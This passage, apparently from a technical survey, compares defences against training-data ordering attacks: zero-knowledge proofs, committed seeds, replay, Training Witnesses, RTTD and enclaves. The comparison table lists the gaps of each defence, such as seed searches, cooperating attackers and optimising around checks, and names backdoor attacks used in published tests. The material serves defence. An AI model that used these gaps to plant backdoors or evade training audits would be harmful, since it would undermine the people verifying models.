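A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that the trainer carried out each update correctly, without revealing the data or the parameters. Such a proof could also cover the shuffle, as *zkUnlearner* proposes for its batches. But if the proof doesn't cover how the trainer chose the batches, the trainer can produce a valid proof for any order.

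Liu and Sharma consider these proofs usually too slow for practical training. The fastest they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If this time grew in proportion to parameter count, a model of Marin's size could need almost an hour per update, and its 192,000 updates could take nearly 20 years. This rough extrapolation ignores parallel computing and Marin's much larger batches. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* adds that zero-knowledge methods still need a binding commitment to the data before the audit.

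### Comparison

| Countermeasure | What it checks | Where it works | What it misses | Cost | Attacks in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling at the point of use | each example is the one requested | disk, file system, data service, prefetching | a compromised framework, script or administrator | about 0.3 s per CIFAR-10 epoch, by estimate | none known |
| RNGGuard | seeds and distributions of random numbers | seed source and core random functions | an order changed after the draw | 22 s or 132 s per epoch instead of 15 s | altered initial weights |
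| Committed seed and memorisation test | the order follows from the dataset | sampler, generator, dishonest trainer | a search over seeds, sorting within a segment | from 1.3% extra computation, plus any retraining | joined runs, invented checkpoints, hidden or missing data |
| Signed log with partial replay | recorded batches produce the recorded model | anywhere, if the verifier also recalculates the order | segments that nobody replays | up to 2 GB per checkpoint for 134 million parameters, plus replay | none by Berghoff, who gives a mathematical analysis |
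| Exact replay | every bit of a training step | anywhere in the run | a search over seeds, unchecked steps | slower arithmetic, and a second run to check everything | none known on data order |
| Training Witnesses | each update follows from its batch | script, data pipeline, storage | genuine batches in a harmful order, unless someone compares the log with a committed order | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | attempts to optimise around the checks |
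| RTTD | models from different providers behave alike | outside training provider | cooperating attackers, possibly matched batches | m × k × (n − 1) extra steps | eight image and two text backdoors |
| Enclave | which program ran | operating system, administrator | flaws in the program, unchecked outside data | no figure for this use | none known |
| Zero-knowledge proof | each update is correct | outside training provider | the choice of order, if the proof leaves it out | just under 1 s per update at 10 million parameters | none known |

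A company that trusts its own training code but not its storage can get most of the protection from the first row with little overhead. Someone who distrusts the trainer needs a committed seed and some form of replay, because the seed fixes the correct order and the replay tests whether the trainer followed it.
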